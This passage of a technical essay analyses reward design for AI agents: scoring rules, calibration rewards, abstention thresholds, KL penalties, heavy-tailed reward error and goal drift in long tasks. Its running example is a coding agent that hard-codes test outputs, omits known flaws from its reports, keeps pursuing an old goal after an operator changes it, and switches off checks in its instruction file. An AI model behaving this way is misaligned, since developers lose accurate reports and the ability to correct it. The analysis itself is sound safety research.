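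A scoring rule turns a stated confidence *q* and an outcome *c* (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) into a penalty. The rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty. Some natural rules, such as the absolute error |*q* − *c*|, are not proper. Under this rule, an agent with a 30% chance of being right expects a penalty of 0.3 + 0.4*q*, so it does best by stating zero confidence.

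The Brier score uses the squared error instead, (*q* − *c*)². Its expected value is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The agent's stated confidence affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise. The agent therefore does best by stating its true probability.

### Combining correctness with calibration

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the ordinary reward for a correct answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Its reward and expected reward are

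$$R = c - (q-c)^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

An agent with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if it states a confidence of 0.3. If it states 1.0, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, which averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

Damani and colleagues prove that the reward favours both calibration and accuracy. For any answer, the agent maximises its expected reward by stating a confidence of *p*, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so the agent does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

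A Brier penalty needs to be combined with a reward for correctness. With the Brier score alone, an answer that has a 30% chance of being right and honestly states 30% confidence loses 0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence loses nothing. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to 0%.

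The logarithmic score is also proper, but it can still cause this failure despite the correctness term. Its penalty is −ln *q* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, so it has no upper limit. An honest agent with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, less than the 0 it would get for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Deliberate failure scores higher whenever the agent's chance of being right is below about 65%. A larger reward for correct answers shrinks this range but never eliminates it. The theorem therefore covers only proper scoring rules with bounded penalties, given a large enough reward for correctness.

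In a toy game, a model had to predict the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. With the logarithmic score, it gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, and its accuracy was 0%, compared with 34.4% with the Brier score. On realistic questions, the logarithmic score did not cause this collapse, and accuracy was 59.5% with the logarithmic score and 62.1% with the Brier score. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains medical agents with a related reward from Stangel and colleagues, framed as a bet in which high confidence brings a large reward if the answer is right and a large loss if it is wrong. According to Damani and colleagues, this reward is a logarithmic score with a cap.

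The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B. One version was trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Another version was trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. The last two columns show averages over datasets that each version was not trained on.

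| Training data | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Correctness minus Brier score | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

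Optimizing for calibration reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on the training tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, stated confidence was still off by more than 20 points on average, and the models sometimes expressed high confidence in several incompatible answers. The improvement in calibration also varied between models. For the newer Qwen3-8B, training with the Brier score gave an expected calibration error of 0.23 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.36 when training rewarded only correctness.

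Even the ECE of 0.03 is weak evidence that the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of right and wrong HotpotQA answers, the right one has the higher stated confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Calibration on a single dataset can also be misleading. The model trained on correctness alone stated 85–100% confidence on everything, so it looked well calibrated on a set of common-sense questions that it happened to get about 90% right.

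### Confidence targets and abstention

A user may prefer a plain "I don't know" to an answer with a number attached. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*), so the expected reward for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is positive only if *p*, the chance of being right, is above the threshold *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2, but that would put the threshold at two-thirds.) If the coding agent has a 60% chance of fixing a bug, claiming a fix scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it should report that it isn't sure. With an 80% chance, claiming a fix would score 0.2 on average.

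Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt these targets, including SWE-bench, which tests software patches. Adding separate tests for overconfidence would leave most benchmarks rewarding guesses. They also want the instructions to state the target, because a model can't adjust its caution to a penalty it isn't given.

*TruthRL* trains a model with a fixed confidence threshold. Its reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and gave it retrieved documents. Right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and wrong ones fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. Training with a two-valued reward produced 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong, so the option to abstain reduced wrong answers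 by 20 percentage points and right ones by fewer than 4. The model abstained on 24% of questions, whereas the coding model in the solver-only training described earlier learned to decline nearly everything.

Abstention reduced correct answers more when the models had no documents to consult. On average across four benchmarks, Llama's wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5% and its right answers from 32.1% to 31.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B, right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, a relative drop of almost a fifth.

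Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining. A reward of −0.5 lowers the confidence threshold for answering to 25%, and +0.5 raises it to 75%. As the reward went from −0.5 to 0 to +0.5, wrong answers on CRAG fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%, while abstentions rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%. They conclude that 0 is best, but their score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, also counts abstentions as zero. If abstentions counted for half a point, the model trained with +0.5 would score about 51.6 and the one trained with 0 would score 49.2. The right reward depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

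### Training one model for many targets

With a fixed penalty, a user who needs more caution has to use a different model. Wu and colleagues tried to avoid this by training one model on randomly chosen targets stated in the prompt, but the model made about the same number of errors whatever the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation.

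Suppose half the answers in a group are right and half are wrong. With a target of 50%, their rewards are 1 and −1, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are +1 and −1. With a target of 90%, the rewards are 1 and −9, the mean is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a penalty of 1 and a penalty of 9. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

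The same problem affects other penalties in a composite objective. In a group with only two distinct scores, the penalty coefficient can determine which behaviour training favours, but it can't make training favour that behaviour more strongly.

He and colleagues still subtract the group's mean but no longer divide by its standard deviation, a change Damani and colleagues had also made. Without that division, the large penalties at high targets dominate training, so the researchers multiply all three rewards by (1 − *t*)^*b*. The factor is the same for every answer at a given target, so it leaves the threshold at *t*. The exponent *b* rises from 0 to 1 during training, which keeps the penalties large while the model learns to tell targets apart and shrinks them later for stability. When the researchers held *b* at 1 throughout, the model abstained about equally often at every target during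 training, even though *b* doesn't change the best policy in theory.

The method was tested on eight benchmarks. Raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions on which a model with 4 billion parameters abstained from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

A model with 30 billion parameters came closer, falling short of the target accuracy by an average of only 0.1 percentage points over all questions. But on SimpleQA-Verified, which asks for obscure facts, the average shortfall was 36.8 points, compared with 37.2 for a model trained only to be correct. The new method made the model answer fewer of these questions, but the answers it gave were hardly more reliable. A user who sets a 90% target would therefore get much lower accuracy on obscure facts.

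He and colleagues also prove that training on stated confidence and training on targets are closely related. A model that states a confidence *q* would answer at every target below *q* and abstain at every target above it. On the scale with *b* = 1, each answer scores *c* − *t*. Twice the total over all targets is

$$2\int_0^q (c-t)\,dt = 2cq - q^2 = c - (q-c)^2$$

where the last step uses the fact that *c* is 0 or 1. This is exactly Damani and colleagues' reward, so RLCR in effect trains for every target at once. In practice, the RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1, so users could not set finer thresholds. The 30-billion-parameter model trained on targets met them more closely than the RLCR model and scored higher on a measure that also rewards answering. At 4 billion parameters, it met the targets more closely but scored lower, 0.214 against 0.235.

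### Discounting an uncertain reward

All these rewards assume that the grader knows which answers are right. A developer may also be unsure of the reward itself, for instance when tests don't cover what an agent did or reviewers disagree about its work. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, makes an agent discount the value of an action when estimates of that value or ratings of the action disagree:

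$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)}$$

Five estimators, each starting from different random values, predict an action's total future reward. Their predictions have mean μ and standard deviation σₘ, while σₕ is the standard deviation of the rewards that three simulated human raters give the action. The weights α and β are both 0.5, and λ sets the overall caution. The agent usually picks the action with the highest *J*. Singha suggests that learned reward models could replace the simulated raters.

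Suppose that, for the coding agent, hard-coding has an average value of 1.0, with σₘ = 0.4 and σₕ = 0.8. A real attempt has an average value of 0.6, with σₘ = σₕ = 0.1. With λ = 2, hard-coding scores 1.0/2.2 = 0.45 and the real attempt scores 0.6/1.2 = 0.50, so the agent makes the real attempt.

Singha tested the method, UARD, on grids with a goal that gives a reward of 10 and trap squares that give a reward of 4 but count against the true objective. In the last 100 episodes on the largest grid, a standard deep Q-learning agent entered traps about 4,290 times and a UARD agent 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because another table in the paper lists only 10 trap visits for UARD on a grid of the same size over the same period. On the smallest grid, the UARD agent's average true return was −4.0, better than ordinary Q-learning's −19.8 but still negative,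 so the evidence that it learned to avoid the trap is clearer than the evidence that it learned to reach the goal.

Further tests on the smallest grid measured the effect of each part of the method. An ordinary agent entered the trap 16.2 times on average. Measuring both kinds of disagreement without discounting for them lowered the average only to 13.5. Discounting for disagreement among the estimators alone lowered it to 4, among the raters alone to 9, and among both to about 0. But Singha had designed one simulated rater to give erratic rewards at traps, so the raters' disagreement showed where the traps were. Disagreement among human raters might not do so.

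The method assumes that disagreement is high wherever the reward is badly wrong. If all five estimators learn from the same test results, they may all score hard-coding at 1.0, and reviewers who see only that the tests pass may give it the same score. Both deviations are then zero, and hard-coding keeps its full score of 1.0 at any λ. Singha acknowledges that estimators can reach "spurious agreement" and relies on the raters to catch it, but this fails if the raters miss the same error.

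When an action's value is negative, the discount raises its score. Dividing −1 by 2 gives −0.5, so disagreement makes a harmful action look less bad. Singha's proof that more disagreement lowers the score applies only to positive values. With positive values, the discount may also penalize good actions, such as an unusual but correct bug fix that the estimators disagree about.

### What a calibrated agent can still hide

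Calibration depends on what the grader counts as right. If passing the tests counts, an agent that hard-codes them and states 100% confidence is perfectly calibrated. It earns 1.0 under Damani and colleagues' reward, while a real attempt with a 60% chance of passing earns 0.36 on average if the agent states its confidence honestly. Adding the calibration term widens the gap between the two from 0.4 to 0.64, so a deception penalty just large enough to deter hard-coding under the task reward alone would now be too small.

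A calibrated agent can also mislead by choosing what to mention. Suppose the coding agent is 95% sure that its patch handles empty files and 90% sure that it breaks large ones. If it reports only the first and is right about such claims 95% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer may approve a patch that the agent expects to cause damage. A scoring rule applies only to claims the agent makes, so it doesn't penalize the agent for leaving out the problem with large files.

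Penalizing every omission would not solve this, because leaving out a doubtful detail can be honest caution. Kalai and colleagues list such omissions among the ordinary ways to signal uncertainty. The company could instead require the agent to state its confidence in a fixed list of claims about every patch, such as that it works on large files and that it contains no hard-coded outputs. The agent could then no longer choose which of its beliefs are scored, but it could still stay silent about problems missing from the list. Someone would also have to establish whether each claim is true in order to score it.

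## Penalties on drift away from the intended objective

Penalties on deception and overconfidence score one answer at a time, whereas drift is a change across many answers. An agent's behaviour drifts when training changes how often it gives each answer, for instance when the share of bugs it handles by hard-coding the expected output rises from 1% to 7%. Its objective drifts when training changes what it in effect pursues, which may not show in its behaviour at first. An agent that pursues working software and one that pursues passing tests write the same code until one finds a way to pass the tests without fixing the bug. An agent can also drift within one long task, with no change to its weights, because the growing record of the task makes it follow its instructions less closely.

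The standard remedy is the KL penalty, which compares the policy with a reference policy. It measures only drift in behaviour and doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. If the coding agent doubles its rate of hard-coding from 1% to 2%, the KL divergence is 0.004 nats. If the agent instead always chooses one of two wordings that the reference policy uses equally often, the divergence is 0.69 nats, over 170 times as much.

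### The policy that a KL penalty favours

Let π₀(*x*) be the reference policy's probability of giving answer *x*, and *r*(*x*) the reward for that answer. Training with a KL penalty maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right]$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is

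$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for the reward, which gives *r*(*x*) = β log(π\*(*x*)/π₀(*x*)) + β log *Z*, and substitute it into the objective. The π₀ terms cancel, leaving

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so only π\* maximizes the objective. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of steps, so the result also covers agents that act many times before they receive a reward.

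Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, in which the reference is the prior belief and the reward is the evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward is perfect. In practice this makes a model's text repetitive and less fluent.

Suppose the coding agent has only two behaviours. The honest one earns a reward of 0.6 and has a reference probability of 0.99, and the deceptive one earns 1.0 and has a reference probability of 0.01. Training multiplies the odds of deception, which start at 1 to 99, by *e* to the power 0.4/β.

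| β | Odds multiplied by | Deceptive share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 55 | 36% |
| 0.05 | 2,981 | 97% |

Halving β squares the multiplier, so a modest change in the coefficient can turn a mostly honest agent into a mostly deceptive one. Deception becomes more likely than honesty when β falls below about 0.087. Cundy and Gleave found a similarly sharp dependence on the KL coefficient in their lie-detector experiments. No positive β brings deception below the reference's 1%, because the penalty only limits how far the reward can raise it. To go lower, the company needs either a more honest reference or a reward that ranks honesty above deception.

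### A fixed reference or a moving one

These figures assume that the reference stays the same throughout training, but developers often change it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long runs the KL term can come to dominate the objective, so the policy almost stops changing. The paper periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimiser, after which learning continues.

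In the two-behaviour example with β = 0.2, each reset lets the reward multiply the odds by 7.4 again.

| Round | Deceptive share before and after | KL from this round's reference | KL from the original policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% → 7% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 7% → 36% | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 36% → 80% | 0.42 | 3.20 |

A developer who looks only at the divergence within each round sees three small numbers that add up to 0.84, but the distance from the original policy is almost four times that. Three rounds at β = 0.2 have the same result as one run at a third of that coefficient, and a fourth round would bring deception to 97%. With a fixed reference, the policy from round 3 would score 0.28 after the penalty, less than half the original policy's score, so training would not have favoured it.

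*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest theoretical argument for resets. It measures how many samples a policy needs on average to produce a best answer. In its counterexample, the starting model needs at most six, yet ordinary policy-gradient training first makes the best answer exponentially rare, even as the average reward rises. This can happen because common answers that are good but not best gain probability faster. The learning signal then almost vanishes, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent this, because the penalty must be weak for the policy to come close to the best reward, and a weak penalty takes effect only after the best answer has become rare.

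With resets, the penalty can be strong in each round without blocking progress over many rounds. Huang and colleagues prove that several training methods of this type reach nearly the best reward, and that the resources they need depend on how good the starting model was. The proof covers a simplified setting in which training adjusts only a final layer on top of fixed features.

Their theorem assumes that the given reward is the goal. If the reward is a proxy, an alignment penalty should prevent the agent from maximizing it, and in the example the agent that maximizes it always deceives. Resets therefore speed up learning but remove the protection of a trusted reference. A company that needs resets could keep the original policy as a second reference and limit the total distance from it, but this would bring back some of the stalling.

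### Why the placement of the penalty matters

Nobody can compute the exact KL divergence between two language models, because it is an average over every possible answer. Training estimates it from samples instead. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare the two most common estimators. If *u* is the reference's probability for a token divided by the policy's, they are

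$$K_1 = -\log u, \qquad K_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

Both average to the true divergence, but *K*₃ varies less between samples and is never negative. The trouble comes with the gradient. When training adjusts the policy, the average penalty changes for two reasons, because each answer's penalty changes and because the policy gives some answers more often. The full gradient therefore has two parts:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[K] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\nabla K + K\,\nabla \log \pi\right]$$

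A penalty in the reward supplies only the second part of the gradient, because training treats rewards as fixed numbers. A penalty in the loss, the function that training software differentiates directly, supplies only the first part. For *K*₁ the first part averages to zero, so placing *K*₁ in the reward gives the correct gradient, while placing it in the loss adds noise but no penalty on average.

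GRPO usually places *K*₃ in the loss. The resulting gradient is −*u*∇log π, which, averaged over the policy's samples, is the gradient of a different quantity, the KL divergence from the reference to the policy. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that the usual direction, from the policy to the reference, concentrates the policy on what the reference does often, while the opposite direction encourages it to keep covering everything the reference does.

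This affects how often the agent deceives. If each behaviour in the example is a single token, training with *K*₃ in the loss settles where 0.4*p*(1 − *p*) = β(*p* − 0.01), with *p* the deceptive share. That share is 51% at β = 0.2, compared with 7% for the correct gradient; 75% compared with 36% at β = 0.1; and 88% compared with 97% at β = 0.05. A coefficient that is safe in one implementation may therefore be unsafe in another. The opposite direction penalises the agent heavily only when honest answers become rare, so an agent that deceives half the time receives only a small penalty.

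Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems with each combination. With *K*₁ in the loss, training became unstable for Qwen at two of the four coefficients and for Llama at three. *K*₃ in the reward made training collapse. *K*₃ in the loss was stable, but *K*₁ in the reward produced models that did better in mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. They measured accuracy, which is weak evidence of whether the models stayed honest. Their training method also doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, and that division would rescale a penalty in the reward.

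*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) offers a correction for developers who prefer to keep the penalty in the loss. A third estimator, *K*₂ (half the squared log-ratio), has the correct gradient there, and the paper combines that gradient with the value of *K*₃. The correction is exact only if the samples come from the current policy. Large training systems often train on answers from a slightly older version of the policy, which biases the gradients again.

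### When the reward has extreme errors

Even a correctly implemented KL penalty can fail if the reward contains rare but enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the sum of the true value *V* and an error *X*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *t*. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while keeping its KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily small.

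The proof works by making huge rewards slightly more common. In the table, the reference policy earns a reward above *t* with probability 1/*t*³ (heavy tail) or *e*⁻ᵗ (light tail). The average reward rises by 10 in each row.

| Tail | Size of the extreme reward | Probability after training | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| Heavy | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 |
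| Light | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9.9 |
| Light | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10.0 |

If the error has a heavy tail, the policy can achieve the same gain in measured reward with a smaller penalty as the error becomes more extreme. The policy then behaves like the reference almost all the time, so its true value hardly changes while its measured reward rises sharply. If the error has a light tail, more extreme errors don't reduce the penalty in this way. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without bound.

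To find out which case applies, they studied two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts from a Llama model. The rewards were mostly consistent with light tails, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. A search for sequences with unusually high rewards also found nothing worth exploiting. If 1% of answers used the best sequence found, the average reward would rise by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

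Light-tailed error doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because the error and the true value are probably not independent. Kwa and colleagues point to earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which optimising against small reward models eventually lowered true quality. A KL penalty may also have little advantage over stopping early. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties gave more proxy reward at the same KL distance but no more true reward.

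A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure. The coding agent's test score lies between 0 and 1, so no single answer can receive a reward of a million, but the agent still becomes 97% deceptive at β = 0.05. Bounding a reward can also misrepresent the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no more reason to avoid a huge loss than a moderate one if both received the same reward.

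### Penalising unfamiliar states

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that a proxy usually works well for ordinary behaviour but fails when optimisation leads to unusual behaviour. They call a reward an *r*-correlated proxy if it has correlation *r* > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy.

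Their penalty differs from the usual one in two ways. It compares how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there, a distribution they call the occupancy measure μ, and it uses the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{base}}} - 1\right]$$

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, so it grows much more slowly as behaviour becomes unusual. In the heavy-tailed example, when the reward increases from 1,000 to 1 million, the chi-squared divergence rises from about 100,000 to 100 million, while the KL divergence falls.

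Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the true reward improves by at least

$$\frac{\Delta J_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where Δ*J* is the change from the base policy and σ the standard deviation under it. The bound holds for any policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does. It also suggests a coefficient for the square root of the chi-squared divergence, namely σ of the proxy times √(1 − *r*²).

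Suppose the base version of the coding agent writes a working fix 59% of the time, fails the tests 40% of the time and hard-codes the expected test outputs 1% of the time. Passing the tests earns a reward of 1, while the true reward is 1 only for a working fix. The correlation between the two rewards is then 0.98, and the suggested penalty coefficient is about 0.10. After the penalty, an agent that always writes working fixes scores 0.92 and one that always hard-codes scores 0.02, although both pass every test. The base version scores 0.60.

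To use this coefficient, the company needs to know the correlation, which requires establishing the true reward for a sample of the base policy's work. The sample must be large enough to include rare behaviour, such as the 1% that hard-codes. The theorem also doesn't cover proxies that are already misleading under the base policy. With only the honest and deceptive behaviours of the earlier example, the tests always score the worse one higher, so the correlation is −1.

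Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five environments. They trained a separate network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart, and used its output to estimate the divergence. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic control | Pandemic policy | Glucose control | Tomato-watering grid |
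|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

The glucose simulation shows why states matter. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes nearly the same actions as the base policy, so a penalty on actions stays small even as the patient's glucose level gradually leaves the healthy range. A coding agent that makes hundreds of small edits could go wrong in the same way. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in such settings.

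In the fifth environment, a chatbot gives a single reply, so penalties on states and on actions are equivalent. The chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between the KL runs. For every method, the researchers reported the coefficient that gave the best true reward, which a developer could not identify without measuring that reward. A later paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), keeps their definition and applies robust optimisation, which optimises for the worst case, to the same kind of proxy.

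### Can developers compare the goals themselves?

All these penalties compare what policies do. Researchers have also developed distances between reward functions, which would be a more direct measure of a change in objective. The best known is EPIC, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It first puts both rewards into a standard form that removes potential-based shaping, which doesn't affect the best policy, and then computes

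$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two standardised rewards. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. A small distance also limits how much an agent can lose by optimising one reward when the other is correct, and computing it requires no policy training. In experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well the resulting policies would do, even in new environments.

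The EPIC distance depends on which situations the comparison includes, as *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes when using EPIC to check an image-based reward. For rewards that depend only on the outcome, the calculation reduces to a correlation. In the coding agent example, the distance between the test score and the true reward is 0.10 when working fixes, failures and hard-coded tests keep their original proportions, and 0.50 when they count equally. *STARC* (2023) sets out a more general framework and compares many combinations of standardising steps and ways of measuring size.

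A company that retrains its reward model halfway through a run could use a distance between reward functions to measure how far the training target has moved. It can't measure drift in the agent's own goal this way, because a trained policy is a network that turns text into probabilities and contains no separate reward function to compare. Inferring a reward function from the agent's behaviour doesn't solve the problem, since many different reward functions explain the same behaviour.

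### Drift within a long task

When an agent receives its goal in a prompt, researchers can at least test whether its behaviour continues to serve that goal. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They prompted the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in, and the two goals required different stocks. Over 30 simulated quarters, they sent the agent news articles and emails containing arguments for the other goal, but no orders to adopt it.

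The drift score measures how far the share of the budget invested in stocks matching the assigned goal falls below its level in a run without pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. With a simple prompt, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. A firmer prompt, which told the agent to pursue its one goal and ignore the other, nearly eliminated drift.

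In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with profit phases of over 90,000 tokens. In the hardest conditions, however, it sometimes failed to sell stocks it already held. All the models were more prone to this inaction than to wrong purchases.

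To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit phase with one token repeated to the same length. The models drifted much less, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents imitate the pattern of their own past behaviour, but most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

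In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the original pressure, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several kept drifting in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In the longest version with a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 fully recovered within ten steps. Other models invested new money correctly but kept the old, unsuitable stocks.

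The effect depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first despite pressure to treat the sickest, most models recovered from an inherited run. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is less ambiguous than trading stocks. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tests drift in multi-step programming tasks where the prompt constrains the code. It finds that drift is much more likely in one direction of a value conflict than in the other, and identifies the model's own values, outside pressure and accumulated context as likely factors.

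Consistency is undesirable when an operator changes the agent's goal. Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the prompt itself after 15 steps, and Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. Training an agent to stay consistent with its earlier behavior could make this worse.

### Why a training penalty may not reach this drift

The KL penalty compares the policy and the reference on the same text. Suppose the record of a task already contains 20 hard-coded fixes, and the reference, given this record, would hard-code the next one with 90% probability. An agent that hard-codes at the same rate has a divergence of zero, while one that always makes a real attempt has a divergence of 2.3. The penalty then discourages the agent from correcting itself. It helps only if the reference resists drift in long contexts.

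The penalty also applies only to the contexts that come up in training. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that training on very long tasks is expensive and that the resulting agents can fit their training environment too closely. It leaves the working models unchanged and trains a separate agent to monitor them and correct drift. Reminders of the goal are a simpler intervention that may also help. In the experiments in *Drift No More?* (2025), drift levelled off instead of growing without limit, and reminders lowered the level at which it settled.

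That paper measures drift against a reference that remains consistent with the goal. A training penalty could similarly compare the agent, with its full record of the task, to a trusted model given only the instructions and the current state of the code. Imitating 20 earlier hard-coded fixes would increase the penalty, but so would using what the agent had legitimately learned during the task, such as which fixes had already failed.

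## Penalties on unstable self-modification

An agent can drift during a long task without changing anything about itself. A coding agent with access to its own files can also modify itself. In behaviour D of the running example, it switches off checks in its instruction file before hard-coding the tests. The task reward does not account for that edit, so a company that wants to discourage it needs a separate penalty term.

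Such an agent can change more than the instruction file. It can save notes to a memory that it reads before later tasks, write new tools, or rearrange the program that controls which model calls run and in what order. If it generates the data for its next round of training, it influences its weights. It can also interfere with the reward channel, for instance by editing the script that runs the tests.

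Developers give agents these abilities because many of the changes are useful. Self-modification is unstable if the changes compound, undo earlier gains, or remove the safeguards meant to evaluate them. Behaviour D removes a safeguard, which makes it especially hard to penalise, because the checks that the agent switches off may be the ones that would have detected the edit.

### What an agent does when offered an easier goal

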